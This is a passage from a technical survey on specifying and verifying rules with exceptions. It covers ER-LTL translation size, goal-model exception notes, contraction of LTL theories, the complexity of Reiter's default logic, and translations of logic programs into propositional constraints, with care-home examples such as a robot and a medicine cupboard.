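A default with k separate exceptions becomes only k + 1 implications. The formula grows much faster in a chain, where each rule is an exception to the one before. There, step 2 copies every condition from the rest of the chain twice, once negated and once not, so each extra rule roughly doubles the length. Translating a chain of n rules produces 2ⁿ⁺¹ − n − 2 occurrences of conditions in total, which is 11 for three rules and more than four million for 21.

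Most of this is redundant. If we simplify after every step, the chain becomes

(c0 ∧ ¬c1 → d0) ∧ (c0 ∧ c1 ∧ ¬c2 → d1) ∧ (c0 ∧ c1 ∧ c2 ∧ ¬c3 → d2) ∧ …

and 21 rules need only 251 occurrences.

Shared labels also make the translation longer. If ten defaults have the same label and that label has ten exceptions, the 20 rules become 110 implications. If an exception's demand contains two defaults that share a label, and the exceptions to that label again contain two such defaults, the number of copies doubles at each level. Simplification may not help, because the copies can refer to different moments.

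A different way of writing the translation avoids the problem. For each label r, let D(r) be a formula that states everything its exceptions require. D(r) contains one conjunct for each rule ⟨r : [s](c ⇝ d)⟩:

c → ((no exception to s applies → d) ∧ D(s))

D(g) is then equivalent to Tr of the whole specification. Because there are no loops, a program can build these formulas one after another and store each of them once, however many others refer to it. The amount of stored text then grows roughly in proportion to the rules. Model checking needs memory that depends on the number of *different* subformulas, so checking a system against an ER-LTL specification stays in PSPACE, as for LTL itself. Baral and Zhao wanted to avoid an increase in complexity, and this achieves it, though a tool that followed their procedure literally would not. (Logic programs allow loops, and for them a short translation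 is not always to be had.)

### Keeping exceptions out of the formula

Even a short formula can be hard for people to read. Requirements engineers use goal models, which break a system's main goals down into subgoals until each one is the responsibility of a single person or component. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2014), in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, consider a goal G with two obstacles, O1 and O2, and a countermeasure for each. A "brute-force" integration gives

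(¬O1 ∧ ¬O2 → G) ∧ (O1 → CG1) ∧ (O2 → CG2)

which has exactly the form that Tr produces. They object that every subgoal of G would then have to deal with the same cases in combination, and that nobody could find the normal case any more.

Exceptions are recorded in notes attached to the original goal, which stays unchanged. "Except O then CG" names a countermeasure CG for an obstacle O, "Provided" adds a condition to the goal, and "RelaxedTo" adds an alternative way to meet it. Each note has a precise translation into the explicit model, and a tool can perform or reverse this translation when the analyst wants. The length of an annotated goal grows linearly with the number of its exceptions.

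An Except note is allowed only if the obstacle, the countermeasure and the known facts about the domain together imply the goal to which the note belongs. ER-LTL has no such condition, so an exception there can replace a demand with any other. In a mine, for example, the goal is that no miner drowns, and normally a pump achieves this by keeping the water down. If the pump fails, the countermeasure is to get every miner out within ten minutes. This adds an exception to the requirement to keep the mine dry but leaves the higher goal unchanged, so anyone who relies only on that goal is unaffected.

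Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tried the method on a model of London's ambulance dispatching system with 42 goals and 71 obstacles. The result had 34 exceptions, all attached to seven goals, one of which had 15. They judged the result by how readable the model was and did not measure verification. The notes don't make verification any easier, because they mean the same as the explicit version.

Readability does affect whether a specification is faithful, though. To show what brute force would lead to, they print a formula for the goal that an allocated ambulance sets off within three minutes. It joins the normal case and three exceptions with "or", and each exception is an implication, such as "if the ambulance stays unavailable, another one sets off within six minutes". An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so an ambulance that was available all along and never moved would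 satisfy the formula as printed. The mistake is easy to make and hard to see in a formula of that length, which supports their case.

### Removing a requirement from the LTL theory

Labels require some foresight. John could not ask for tea until he had restated his goal with a label on "coffee". The alternative, which logicians call contraction, is to remove a requirement directly from the LTL theory while giving up as little else as possible.

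*Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) studies contraction operators that depend on a preference relation that orders traces by plausibility. To remove a requirement φ, the operator adds the most plausible traces that violate φ to the permitted ones. The new theory contains whatever is true on all the traces in this larger set.

Suppose the theory is "always p" and runs on which q eventually happens count as more plausible than runs on which it never does. The most plausible violations of "always p" are then the runs on which p fails at some point and q happens at some point. Adding them gives F q ∨ G p, the same specification that Baral and Zhao obtained with an exception. Since contraction only adds traces, any system that satisfied the old theory also satisfies the new one.

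The theory and the preferences must have a finite representation for a computer to process them. *Constructive Preference Relations* builds on *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024), which uses Büchi automata, finite automata that read infinite traces. An automaton represents the preferences by reading two traces side by side and accepting the pair if the second is more plausible.

But a preference relation works only if there is at least one most plausible violation whenever φ can be violated. "The later the robot first breaks the rule, the better" fails this condition, though it sounds sensible. For every run on which p first fails at step n, there is a more plausible one on which it first fails at step n + 1, so no violation of "always p" is most plausible. The operator therefore adds no exceptions, and the requirement stays the same.

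Gaißer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton meets the condition. They encode the configurations of a simple type of Turing machine as traces and construct the automaton so that it ranks each configuration's successor above the configuration itself. If the machine can run forever from some configuration, there is an endless chain of better and better traces with no best one. Whether such a configuration exists is known to be undecidable. A search will eventually find any violation of the condition, but no general system of certificates can show that the condition holds, so no list of safe constructions can cover all the acceptable preference relations.

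This is less damaging than it sounds, because the theorem concerns the checking of arbitrary preference relations and not contraction itself. The same paper gives several constructions that meet the condition by design. An author can sort all traces into a finite number of ranks, as we did with q, or prefer traces on which some formula becomes true sooner, or prefer traces that differ less from the permitted ones, and can combine such preferences in order of priority. (Full rationality also requires a second condition, on traces between which there is no preference. This one is decidable, in exponential time. Gaißer and colleagues suspect that the main condition remains undecidable even when the other holds, but have not proved it.)

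Contraction only removes requirements, so replacing coffee with tea would take a contraction followed by a new constraint. The verifier would then need to check only the new constraint, an improvement on John's labelled rules. But John would have to express his drink preferences as an ordering of infinite traces.

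## Reiter's default logic: the cost of working out what the rules require

Baral and Zhao could give every ER-LTL specification a single translation because they excluded defaults that are exceptions to each other. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) introduced a logic that allows any set of defaults, including those that conflict. This logic is attractive for verification because nobody can list in advance every condition on which compliance with a specification depends, which Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2012) call the qualification problem in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*. But in this logic, working out what the rules require in one situation, even before considering any system or trace, is probably harder than deciding whether a propositional formula is valid.

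### Defaults and extensions

A default has the form

α : β / γ

where α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. It means that if α follows from what we know, and β is consistent with it, we may conclude γ. ("Justification" is a slightly misleading name, since nobody has to give any evidence for β.) A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W is a set of formulas that we know for certain and D is a set of defaults.

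An extension is the set of all conclusions that result from one acceptable way of applying the defaults. To test whether a set E is an extension, we start from W and repeat two steps until nothing new appears:

1. Add everything that follows in classical logic from the formulas collected so far.
2. For each default α : β / γ, add γ if α is among the formulas collected so far and β is consistent with E.

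E is an extension if the result is exactly E. Step 2 compares β with E rather than with the formulas collected so far, so we have to guess E before we can test it.

Consider room 12 again, at night, with a dose of medicine due. Let "in" mean that the robot goes in. W contains the facts "night" and "dose" and two hard rules, that the robot logs every visit at night and that it logs every missed dose:

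- (night ∧ in) → log
- (dose ∧ ¬in) → log

D contains two defaults:

- night : ¬in / ¬in
- dose : in / in

If we guess that the robot stays out, the night default applies and the medicine default does not, because "in" contradicts the guess. This gives one extension, E1. The opposite guess gives another, E2. There is no third extension. If E contained neither "in" nor "¬in", both defaults would apply and produce a contradiction. If E contained both, neither justification would be consistent with it, so neither default would apply.

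| Formula | In E1 | In E2 | Credulous consequence | Sceptical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | no | yes | yes | no |
| ¬in | yes | no | yes | no |
| in ∧ ¬in | no | no | no | no |
| log | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No extension contains both "in" and "¬in", so we cannot combine credulous conclusions as we would combine theorems. A sceptical reasoner concludes neither, but it still concludes that the robot must log something.

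The number of extensions can grow quickly. Ten rooms with the same conflict have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 extensions between them.

### Rules with no extension

A default theory can also have no extension. *Default Logic and Bounded Treewidth* (Fichte, Hecher and Schindler, 2017) gives an example with two defaults and an empty W. We can read a as "the robot visits the resident" and b as "the carer visits the resident". An empty prerequisite always holds.

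- : a / a ∨ b. If a visit by the robot is possible, then the robot or the carer visits.
- : ¬a / ¬b. If it is possible that the robot does not visit, then the carer does not visit.

Every guess about which defaults apply fails. If both apply, their conclusions together imply a, which contradicts the justification of the carer default. If only one or neither applies, the justification of some unused default is consistent with the result, so that default should have applied too.

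A sceptical reasoner accepts whatever belongs to every extension. When there are no extensions, every formula meets this condition. A verifier that reports sceptical consequences would therefore confirm that somebody visits the resident, that nobody does, and that the robot is safe. By the definition of sceptical consequence, all three answers are correct. A credulous reasoner would accept nothing, not even a ∨ ¬a, and this suggests a check that a verifier should run first: a theory has an extension exactly if some formula that is always true is a credulous consequence of it. (Contradictory facts cause a different failure. If W is inconsistent, the theory has one extension, which contains every formula, so both reasoners accept everything.)

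Reiter showed that the problem cannot arise if every default is normal, meaning that its justification is the same as its conclusion. Both defaults for room 12 are normal. But to make the alarm an exception to the night ban, we would naturally write

night : ¬in ∧ ¬alarm / ¬in

which stops applying once W contains "alarm". This default is only semi-normal, meaning that its justification implies its conclusion but also contains something more. Theories with semi-normal defaults can lack extensions, so the guarantee disappears with the most ordinary kind of exception.

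### Choosing and deducing

Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, and Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, independently determined the complexity of these questions. Deciding whether a theory has an extension and deciding whether a formula is a credulous consequence are both Σ2p-complete. Deciding whether a formula is a sceptical consequence is Π2p-complete. Stillman proved that restricting the defaults does little to reduce this complexity. The results for credulous and sceptical consequence hold even if all defaults are normal, and the result for the existence of extensions holds even if all are semi-normal.

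Membership in Σ2p is the easier half of the credulous result to prove. An extension is an infinite set of formulas, but the defaults that apply in it determine it, so a program can guess a list of them. It then uses a propositional solver to check that the prerequisites follow, the justifications are consistent, no other default should have applied, and the formula in question follows from the resulting extension.

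The lower bound follows by reduction from the standard Σ2p-complete problem ∃X∀Y φ, which is deciding whether some setting of the variables in X makes the formula φ true for all values of the variables in Y. The reduction leaves W empty and includes, for each variable x in X, the two defaults : x / x and : ¬x / ¬x. Exactly one of the two applies in every extension, so there is one extension for each setting of X. The extension doesn't constrain Y, so it contains φ exactly when φ is true under that setting for all values of Y. Therefore φ is a credulous consequence exactly when ∃X∀Y φ is true. The theory can be written down in linear time, so a fast method for credulous reasoning would give a fast method for every problem in Σ2p.

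The sceptical bound needs one more default, because φ belongs to *every* extension of this theory exactly if it is valid, and deciding validity is only coNP-complete. To encode ∀X∃Y ψ, we add the default : p ∧ ψ / p ∧ ψ, where p is a new variable, and ask whether p is a sceptical consequence. An extension lacks p exactly if its setting of X makes ψ unsatisfiable, so p belongs to every extension exactly if ∀X∃Y ψ is true.

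The construction separates two sources of hardness, choosing which defaults apply (X) and deducing what follows from that choice (Y). *Strong Backdoors for Default Logic* (2016) similarly separates guessing the applicable defaults and their order from verifying that they lead to an extension. When there is nothing to choose, only propositional deduction remains, which is in coNP, and when deduction is easy, only an NP search remains.

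### Checking a single situation

We can evaluate a propositional formula in linear time once all its variables have values. The same task is much harder for a default theory. Liberatore and Schaerf proved in 1998 that it is Σ2p-complete to decide whether a given assignment of truth values is a model of some extension, a result included in Thomas and Vollmer's survey, *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*. For a robot, this means deciding whether one fully recorded moment was acceptable under at least one way of applying the rules.

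One might expect the record to settle which defaults apply, but it need not. Suppose that for each x in X there are two flags, x⁺ and x⁻, with the defaults

- : ¬x⁻ / x⁺
- : ¬x⁺ / x⁻

Every extension contains one flag from each pair, so a situation in which all the flags are true is compatible with any of these choices. A further default concludes w whenever the chosen flags leave some way of making φ false. Its justification is ¬φ together with x⁺ → x and x⁻ → ¬x for every x. If w is false in the situation, the situation is a model of an extension only if this default does not apply in that extension. The situation is therefore a model of some extension exactly if ∃X∀Y φ is true. The proof in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) also uses a final default whose conclusion w is false in the given model.

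This construction needs defaults that are not normal. With normal defaults, the record determines which defaults apply. A default whose conclusion is false in the situation cannot apply in any extension that has the situation as a model. A default whose conclusion is true there, and whose prerequisite follows, has a consistent justification and must apply. A program can therefore apply defaults of the second kind until none is left, then check that the conclusion of each remaining default whose prerequisite follows contradicts the result. This takes a polynomial number of calls to a solver for propositional formulas, so the problem is in the class Δ2p, which is probably smaller than Σ2p.

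Checking a whole extension is also easier than checking a single situation. *Redundancy in Logic III* states that, for Reiter's logic, a logarithmic number of solver calls is enough to check whether a given set is an extension, because the set already determines which defaults apply.

Circumscription is close to the normal case. If we take McCarthy's axioms as W and add the default : ¬ab / ¬ab for each possible abnormality ab, the extensions correspond to the minimal sets of abnormalities, and a formula follows sceptically exactly when it follows under circumscription. For the Yale shooting problem, this gives two extensions, and Fred is alive at the end in one of them. Deciding what follows is Π2p-complete in both cases. But checking that a single situation is a minimal model is in coNP, because we only need to show that no model of the axioms has fewer abnormalities.

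The complexity of checking situations matters when new facts arrive. If we only want to know whether one sceptical conclusion survives an added fact, we can repeat the original check on the larger theory, which is again a Π2p problem. But if other people rely on the whole set of conclusions, we may want to know whether the new fact leaves all of it unchanged. *Redundancy in Logic III* proves that this is Π3p-hard, one level higher in the hierarchy, even for a single added fact. Two theories have the same sceptical conclusions only if the same situations are models of their extensions, so we have to solve Liberatore and Schaerf's Σ2p problem for every situation. In classical logic, an added fact leaves the conclusions unchanged exactly when it already followed from the theory, so a single validity check is enough.

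### Certificates for default conclusions

A certificate that "in" is a credulous consequence for room 12 is short:

- The medicine default applies, because "dose" is in W, and a situation in which the robot goes in and logs the visit shows that "in" is consistent with E2.
- The night default does not apply, because its justification contradicts "in".
- E2 contains "in", because it is the conclusion of the medicine default.

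In general, a certificate for a credulous conclusion lists the defaults that apply, with an example situation for each claim of consistency and a classical proof for each claim that something follows. The list and the situations are always short, but the proofs may be long.

If every credulous conclusion had a short certificate, a Σ2p-complete problem would be in NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. The same is true of sceptical conclusions. Short proofs are not guaranteed for ordinary propositional validity either. A proof system in which every valid formula has a short proof exists if and only if NP = coNP. That equality would also collapse the hierarchy to NP, so default conclusions of both kinds would then have short certificates. Default logic therefore has short certificates for all its conclusions if and only if propositional logic has short proofs for all its valid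 formulas.

In practice the sceptical case is even more awkward, because the certificate has to cover every extension. For the ten rooms, a certificate that covered each extension separately would have 1,024 parts.

Logicians have designed formal proof systems for such arguments. Bonatti and Olivetti's *Sequent calculi for propositional nonmonotonic logics* (2002) presents calculi for non-monotonic reasoning, including rules for credulous and sceptical default consequence. An ordinary calculus derives only statements of the form "φ follows from Γ". To apply a default, we also have to establish that the negation of its justification does *not* follow. These calculi have a complementary set of rules for deriving that a formula does not follow, which *Sequent-Type Proof Systems for Three-Valued Default Logic* (2019) describes as a distinguishing feature.

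The complementary rules break formulas into their parts. To show that φ ∧ ψ does not follow from Γ, for example, it is enough to show that φ does not. Eventually only variables remain, and if no variable appears both among the premises and among the possible conclusions, we can make the premises true and the conclusions false. The derivation never branches and each step removes a connective, so it has no more steps than the formulas have connectives. In propositional default logic, then, a short derivation can certify that nothing contradicts a justification, and a certificate is long only because of the classical proofs or the number of extensions.

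This changes when formulas contain quantifiers such as "for every resident". Let φ be any first-order sentence, and consider the default theory with empty W and the single default : ¬φ / ¬φ. Its extension contains ¬φ exactly when φ is not valid. A program can list all valid sentences by generating proofs. If another program could list all sentences that are not valid, we could run the two side by side and decide validity, which Church and Turing proved impossible. So no program can list the conclusions of every first-order default theory.

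First-order default reasoning is therefore not even semi-decidable, as Reiter found when he introduced the logic. It also follows that no proof system for it can be both sound and complete, because a program could then list every conclusion by generating the proofs in turn. Reiter gave a complete proof theory for normal defaults, but its proofs must meet a consistency condition that no algorithm can confirm in every case. A verifier can remain sound, though not complete, by approving a system only when it can confirm consistency.

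### Simpler formulas

If the rules are simple enough, the worst case may not arise. Beyersdorff and colleagues classified every fragment of propositional default logic obtained by limiting which connectives may appear. The table gives some of their results for credulous consequence.

| Connectives allowed | Can other conclusions defeat a justification? | Credulous consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All | yes | Σ2p-complete |
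| Only "not" | yes | NP-complete |
| Only "and" and "or" | no | coNP-complete |
| Only "and" | no | P-complete |

Deduction is easy when formulas use only "not", but there can still be exponentially many extensions to choose from. Formulas that use only "and" and "or" give exactly one extension, so the only remaining work is deduction.

The lower-complexity fragments are of little use for safety rules, for the reason given in the middle column. If formulas contain only "and" and "or", setting every variable to true satisfies all of them. No justification can then conflict with the conclusions, so no exception can stop a default from applying. Throughout the classification, credulous reasoning is at least NP-hard wherever one default's conclusion can defeat another's justification.

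A second classification, which Thomas and Vollmer credit to Chapdelaine and colleagues, limits the types of clause instead of the connectives. An example is Horn clauses, which are rules such as "if it is night and a dose is due, then log it". For these, credulous reasoning is NP-complete. It becomes polynomial if the all-true situation, or the all-false one, satisfies every formula, and in that case exceptions again have no effect. (The defeasible logic for which Maher proved a linear bound keeps its exceptions, but it does without extensions.)

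Deduction is fast with Horn clauses. *Strong Backdoors for Default Logic* shows that checking a candidate extension takes polynomial time for them, and applies this result to theories that become Horn once a few variables, called the "backdoor", have values. A program can try every combination of those values and check the resulting candidates, though finding the candidates may still take a search.

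### Rules that interact only locally

Another approach allows arbitrary formulas but limits how the rules interact. Rules about room 12 share many variables with each other and few with rules about room 13. To measure this, we can draw a graph with a vertex for each variable and each default. Edges connect each default to every variable in it, and any two variables that occur together in a prerequisite, a justification or a conclusion. The treewidth of the graph measures how far it is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1.

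If the treewidth is small, we can cover the graph with small overlapping groups of vertices arranged in a tree. Fichte and colleagues' algorithm works from the leaves to the root. For each group, it stores the partial choices of defaults that could still lead to an extension, along with smaller choices that might disqualify them. It discards whatever no longer affects the rest of the tree. The algorithm decides whether an extension exists in time linear in the size of the theory. It can also count the sets of defaults that generate extensions in quadratic time, or list them one by one.

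But the running time is triple exponential in the treewidth k. If the factor were exactly 2^(2^(2^k)), it would be 16 for k = 1, 65,536 for k = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ for k = 3. This is still an improvement on the earlier result. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Default Logic and Autoepistemic Logic* (2011) had proved that linear time is possible for any fixed treewidth, but it used a general theorem whose factor, according to Fichte and colleagues, is at least quintuple exponential. The 2011 paper also proved that, unless P = NP, the defaults need a simple structure even when the facts are easy to reason about.

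A better algorithm would probably not gain much. *Lower Bounds for QBFs of Bounded Treewidth* (Fichte, Hecher and Pfandler, 2019) shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, each block of alternating quantifiers in a formula adds an exponential in the treewidth, so ∃X∀Y φ requires time double exponential in the treewidth. The hypothesis is a widely accepted conjecture that propositional satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. If the same bound applies to default logic, a better algorithm could remove at most one of the three exponentials.

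The double exponential persists in related formalisms under stricter or different measures of structure. *On the Structural Hardness of Answer Set Programming* (2024) proves, under the same hypothesis, that it remains for logic programs whose rules can have "or" in their conclusions, even if each variable interacts only with its near neighbours in some linear order. *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width* (2025) obtains a similar bound for formal argumentation, where arguments attack one another, using a measure that can stay small even when nearly all the arguments interact with one another.

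A care home's rules might have small treewidth however many rooms it has. A variable that appears in every rule, such as "night", raises the treewidth by at most one. Because the running time is triple exponential in the treewidth, even that increase can slow the computation greatly, so a program should substitute any known values of such variables before it builds the graph.

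## Logic programs: how large the translated constraints become

Much of the difficulty of default logic comes from allowing arbitrary formulas in the defaults. Logic programs allow only atoms, which are basic statements such as "the nurse is suspended". A rule has the form

a ← b1, …, bn, not c1, …, not cm

and means that a holds if all the b's hold and we cannot derive any of the c's. With one b and one c, this is Reiter's default b : ¬c / a. Marek, Rajasekar and Truszczyński, in *Complexity of computing with extended propositional logic programs*, showed how much the restriction helps. Deciding whether there is an acceptable way of applying the rules is NP-complete for rules over atoms, but Σ2p-complete as soon as the rules may contain disjunctions of three atoms or negated atoms.

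NP-complete problems are a good target for compilation because SAT solvers, which look for truth values that make a propositional formula true, can often handle very large formulas. But compilation only helps if the resulting formula is not enormously longer than the rules.

### Stable models

Suppose a care home has these rules for its medicine cupboard:

1. open ← nurse, not suspended
2. suspended ← complaint, not cleared
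3. nurse ←
4. complaint ←

A nurse may open the cupboard unless she is suspended (rule 1), and a complaint suspends her unless an inquiry clears her (rule 2). Rules 3 and 4 are facts. No rule derives "cleared", so rule 2 applies and blocks rule 1.

With more rules it may be unclear where to start, because what we can derive depends on what we cannot. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz solved this in 1988 by guessing the answer and then testing it, much as Reiter did with extensions. To test whether a set M of atoms is a stable model:

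1. Delete every rule that contains "not c" for some c in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from these simplified rules. M is a stable model if the result is exactly M.

For M = {nurse, complaint, suspended}, step 1 deletes rule 1 and step 2 turns rule 2 into "suspended ← complaint". We can then derive exactly the atoms in M, so M is stable. The set {nurse, complaint, open} is not stable, because the simplified rules also yield "suspended". If we add the fact "cleared", the only stable model is {nurse, complaint, cleared, open}, so we lose the conclusion "suspended" and gain "open".

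A logic program can have several stable models or none. The rules "p ← not q" and "q ← not p" have two, {p} and {q}, while "p ← not p" on its own has none. Checking whether a given set of atoms is a stable model takes polynomial time, whereas the corresponding check in default logic is Σ2p-complete.

### Clark's completion

The simplest translation into propositional logic is Clark's completion. For each atom, it collects all the rules that have the atom as their conclusion and treats them as the complete list of reasons for it, as Reiter's successor-state axioms do for the causes of a change. The cupboard rules become:

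- open ↔ nurse ∧ ¬suspended
- suspended ↔ complaint ∧ ¬cleared
- nurse ↔ ⊤
- complaint ↔ ⊤
- cleared ↔ ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means false, the opposite of ⊤. The stable model we found is the only assignment that satisfies all five formulas. The translation is also short, since each rule appears once. When someone adds the fact "cleared", the compiler has to replace the last formula with "cleared ↔ ⊤", so the new constraints contradict the old ones instead of extending them.

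### Permissions that support only each other

Completion can go wrong when rules depend on each other in a circle. Let p mean that Ana may open the cupboard and q that Ben may, and suppose that each of their departments copies the other's access list:

- p ← q
- q ← p

Neither permission has any other basis, so we can derive neither, and the only stable model is the empty set. But the completion, p ↔ q and q ↔ p, is also true if both permissions are granted.

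Fangzhen Lin and Yuting Zhao repaired this in 2002 by adding loop formulas. A loop is a set of atoms that depend on one another through conditions without "not". (A single atom forms a loop if it is a condition of its own rule.) For each loop, we take the rules that derive one of its atoms without using any of them as a condition. Under the loop formula, all atoms in the loop are false if none of these rules applies. The loop in the Ana and Ben example has no such rule, so its formula is ¬p ∧ ¬q. If we add "p ← r", where r means that Ana is a nurse, the formula becomes ¬r → (¬p ∧ ¬q). Lin and Zhao proved that the models of the completion and the loop formulas together are exactly the stable models. *Loop Formulas for Circumscription* (Lee and Lin, 2004) applied the same idea to McCarthy's circumscription.

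The harm from using the uncorrected completion depends on what the verifier is proving. Every stable model satisfies the completion, but the completion may also have models that are not stable. Using it is safe when proving that something holds in every stable model, for example that nobody suspended has access. A property that holds in all models of the completion also holds in the stable ones, so the extra models can only cause false alarms.

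If the rules instead define what a system is permitted to do, extra models are dangerous. For example, an electronic lock that opens for both Ana and Ben satisfies the completion, so the verifier would return "satisfied" although the lock violates the policy. Extra models can also make inconsistent rules pass a consistency check. If we add "x ← not p, not x" to the two rules, no stable model exists, but the completion is still satisfied when p and q are true and x is false.

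### Translations over the same atoms

The number of loops can be exponential. If each of 20 people has access whenever any of the others does, the policy contains 380 rules, but every group of two or more people is a loop, so there are 1,048,555 loop formulas. One formula for the whole group would be enough in this example, but the example does not show whether a better choice of formulas always keeps the translation short.

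Lifschitz and Alexander Razborov proved in 2006 that some logic programs have no polynomial-size translation into propositional formulas over the same atoms, assuming that P ⊄ NC¹/poly, as Shen and Zhao (2014) write it in *Canonical Logic Programs are Succinctly Incomparable with Propositional Formulas*. Under this assumption, some problem in P has no polynomial-size propositional formulas, even with a separate formula for each input length. Lifschitz and Razborov considered a variant of a problem called PATH, which is P-complete. Logic programs of polynomial size can represent it, in the sense that their stable models are exactly the inputs with the answer "yes". If polynomial-size formulas over the same atoms had the same models, then every problem in P would have polynomial-size formulas, contradicting the assumption.

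We can always rearrange a polynomial-size formula so that its connectives are nested only to logarithmic depth. Rules can derive one conclusion from another through a very long chain, and the assumption is plausible because most researchers doubt that all such computations can be made that shallow.

Formulas can also be much shorter than rules. Shen and Zhao prove that logic programs need exponentially many rules to express that an odd number of atoms are true, even if the rules can contain double negations ("not not x"). Their pattern for writing such programs takes seven rules for four atoms and 262,163 for 20. Propositional formulas of polynomial size can express the same condition, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

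### Compiling once and checking often

A care home might be willing to use a month of computer time to translate its rules once, so that it can then check each night's events quickly. In *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, Cadoli, Donini, Liberatore and Schaerf work out when this is possible. They divide a reasoning problem into a fixed part, the rules, and a varying part, which is either a situation to check or a conclusion to test. The problem is compilable to a class such as P if we can convert the rules, in any amount of time, into a data structure of polynomial size that leaves the remaining problem in that class.

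The limit on size is essential because without it, we could compile any set of rules into a table that lists a verdict for every situation. But with 40 true-or-false facts, the table would have more than a trillion rows.

The table below shows the complexity of two tasks for the rules as written and after the best possible compilation. If the class listed is not P, the problem is complete for that class.

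| Formalism | Checking a situation | The same, compiled | Testing a conclusion | The same, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| Logic programs, stable models | P | P | coNP | coNP |
| Circumscription | coNP | coNP | Π2p | Π2p |
| Default logic, sceptical | Σ2p | Σ2p | Π2p | Π2p |
| "When in doubt, throw it out" | Σ2p | P | Π2p | coNP |

The last row describes a method of revising a set of requirements when a new one contradicts them. We keep only the old requirements that belong to every largest subset consistent with the new one. Finding these requirements is hard, but we have to do it only once, and the result is an ordinary list of formulas no longer than the original, so a slow compiler solves the problem in this case.

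For circumscription and default logic, compilation does not help in the worst case. The proof for default logic uses a fixed set of defaults that can represent many different hard problems. For a given number of variables, the defaults contain a switch for every possible clause of three literals (a disjunction of three variables or negated variables). Ten variables give 960 such clauses, not counting those that repeat a variable. The switches are facts about the situation, and each formula made up of these clauses corresponds to a setting of them. As in Liberatore and Schaerf's construction, the situation is then a model of some extension exactly if a statement of the form ∃X∀Y about the chosen formula is true.

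The rules are therefore the same for all formulas of a given size, and the hard problem is in the facts. Suppose we could compile the rules into a data structure of polynomial size that made checking situations easier. A single such structure would then make all ∃X∀Y problems of that size easier. If this were possible for every size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. For the care home, this means that a month of preparation may not make the nightly checks fast, because new facts can pose a new hard problem every night. It also means that no translation of default logic into propositional constraints preserves the models and stays polynomial in size, unless the hierarchy collapses. (This is a statement about the worst case. Reiter's successor-state axioms are a short translation of one particular default.)

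### New atoms for the order of derivation

The table puts logic programs in the same classes as propositional logic, although Lifschitz and Razborov proved that short translations between them do not always exist. The two results are compatible because Cadoli and his co-authors let the translation use a new vocabulary, as long as a small circuit can convert each situation into that vocabulary.

*Representing Normal Programs with Clauses* (Janhunen, 2004) uses this freedom to replace the loop formulas. The translation numbers each true atom in a loop by the step at which we first derive it. Besides the completion, it requires each of these atoms to have an applicable rule whose conditions from the same loop all have lower numbers. If Ana and Ben have only each other's permission, the number for p must be one more than the number for q and vice versa, which is impossible. If Ana is a nurse,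 we can derive p from r at step 1 and q from p at step 2.

The translation stores the numbers in binary, with new atoms as digits. For 1,000 atoms that all depend on one another, ten digits per number are enough. The total length grows in proportion to the length of the program times the logarithm of the number of atoms, which is much shorter than a million loop formulas. Each stable model corresponds to exactly one model of the translation, with the same values for the original atoms. Some solvers can handle integers directly, and *Generalizing Level Ranking Constraints for Monotone and Convex Aggregates* (2023) describes versions of the translation for them that express the requirement as an inequality between the numbers of two atoms.

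The new atoms complicate verification. To prove that the lock never does anything the policy forbids, the verifier has to search for a situation that the translation excludes. If it just negates the translation, the solver can choose wrong digits for a permitted situation and report it as a violation. The verifier is still sound, but it could produce many false alarms. To avoid them, the verifier can use a circuit to compute, step by step, what the rules derive in the given situation, and negate only the final comparison. The result is longer, but its size is still polynomial.

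Janhunen's translation is also not modular. We cannot translate rules one at a time, because a new rule can create or enlarge a loop, and the old numbers may then have too few digits. Janhunen cites proofs that no faithful translation into clauses can be modular. New atoms keep the constraints short, but we still have to recompile when the rules change.

### Rules with "or" in the conclusion

Even with new atoms, short translations are unlikely to exist for all disjunctive programs, whose rules can have "or" in the conclusion. For example, "anna ∨ bram ← night" means that at night Anna or Bram carries the key. The simplified rules in the test for stability may then have several minimal models, and M is stable if it is one of them. Confirming that no smaller model exists is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a disjunctive program has a stable model is Σ2p-complete. A polynomial-time translation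 to SAT would put the latter problem in NP and collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

According to *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009), the known translations into propositional logic therefore usually either apply only to restricted programs or grow exponentially in the worst case. A common restriction is to head-cycle-free programs, in which two atoms in the same conclusion never belong to the same loop. We can rewrite these without "or" and then translate them as before. *Dual-normal Logic Programs* (2015) gives a polynomial-size translation for another class, in which each rule may have several atoms in its conclusion but at most one condition without "not". The key rule for Anna and Bram satisfies both restrictions.

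### Replacing part of a specification

An engineer may want to simplify some of the rules before compiling them, or replace them with a version that is easier to translate. Whether this is safe depends on what other people will add later. Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005), in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*, compare three conditions for two logic programs P and Q:

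- Ordinary equivalence: P and Q have the same stable models.
- Uniform equivalence: they have the same stable models after we add any set of facts to both.
- Strong equivalence: they have the same stable models after we add any set of rules to both.

Suppose P contains the rule "open ← nurse, not suspended" and the fact "nurse", while Q contains just the facts "open" and "nurse". Both have the single stable model {nurse, open}, so a tool might simplify P to Q because nobody is suspended. This removes the exception, so if we then add the fact "suspended", the nurse may still open the cupboard under Q but not under P.

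Programs can also agree after any added facts and still differ after an added rule. The following pair has the same structure as one that Eiter and his co-authors use:

- P: log ← not carer; log ← carer
- Q: log ← not alarm; log ← alarm

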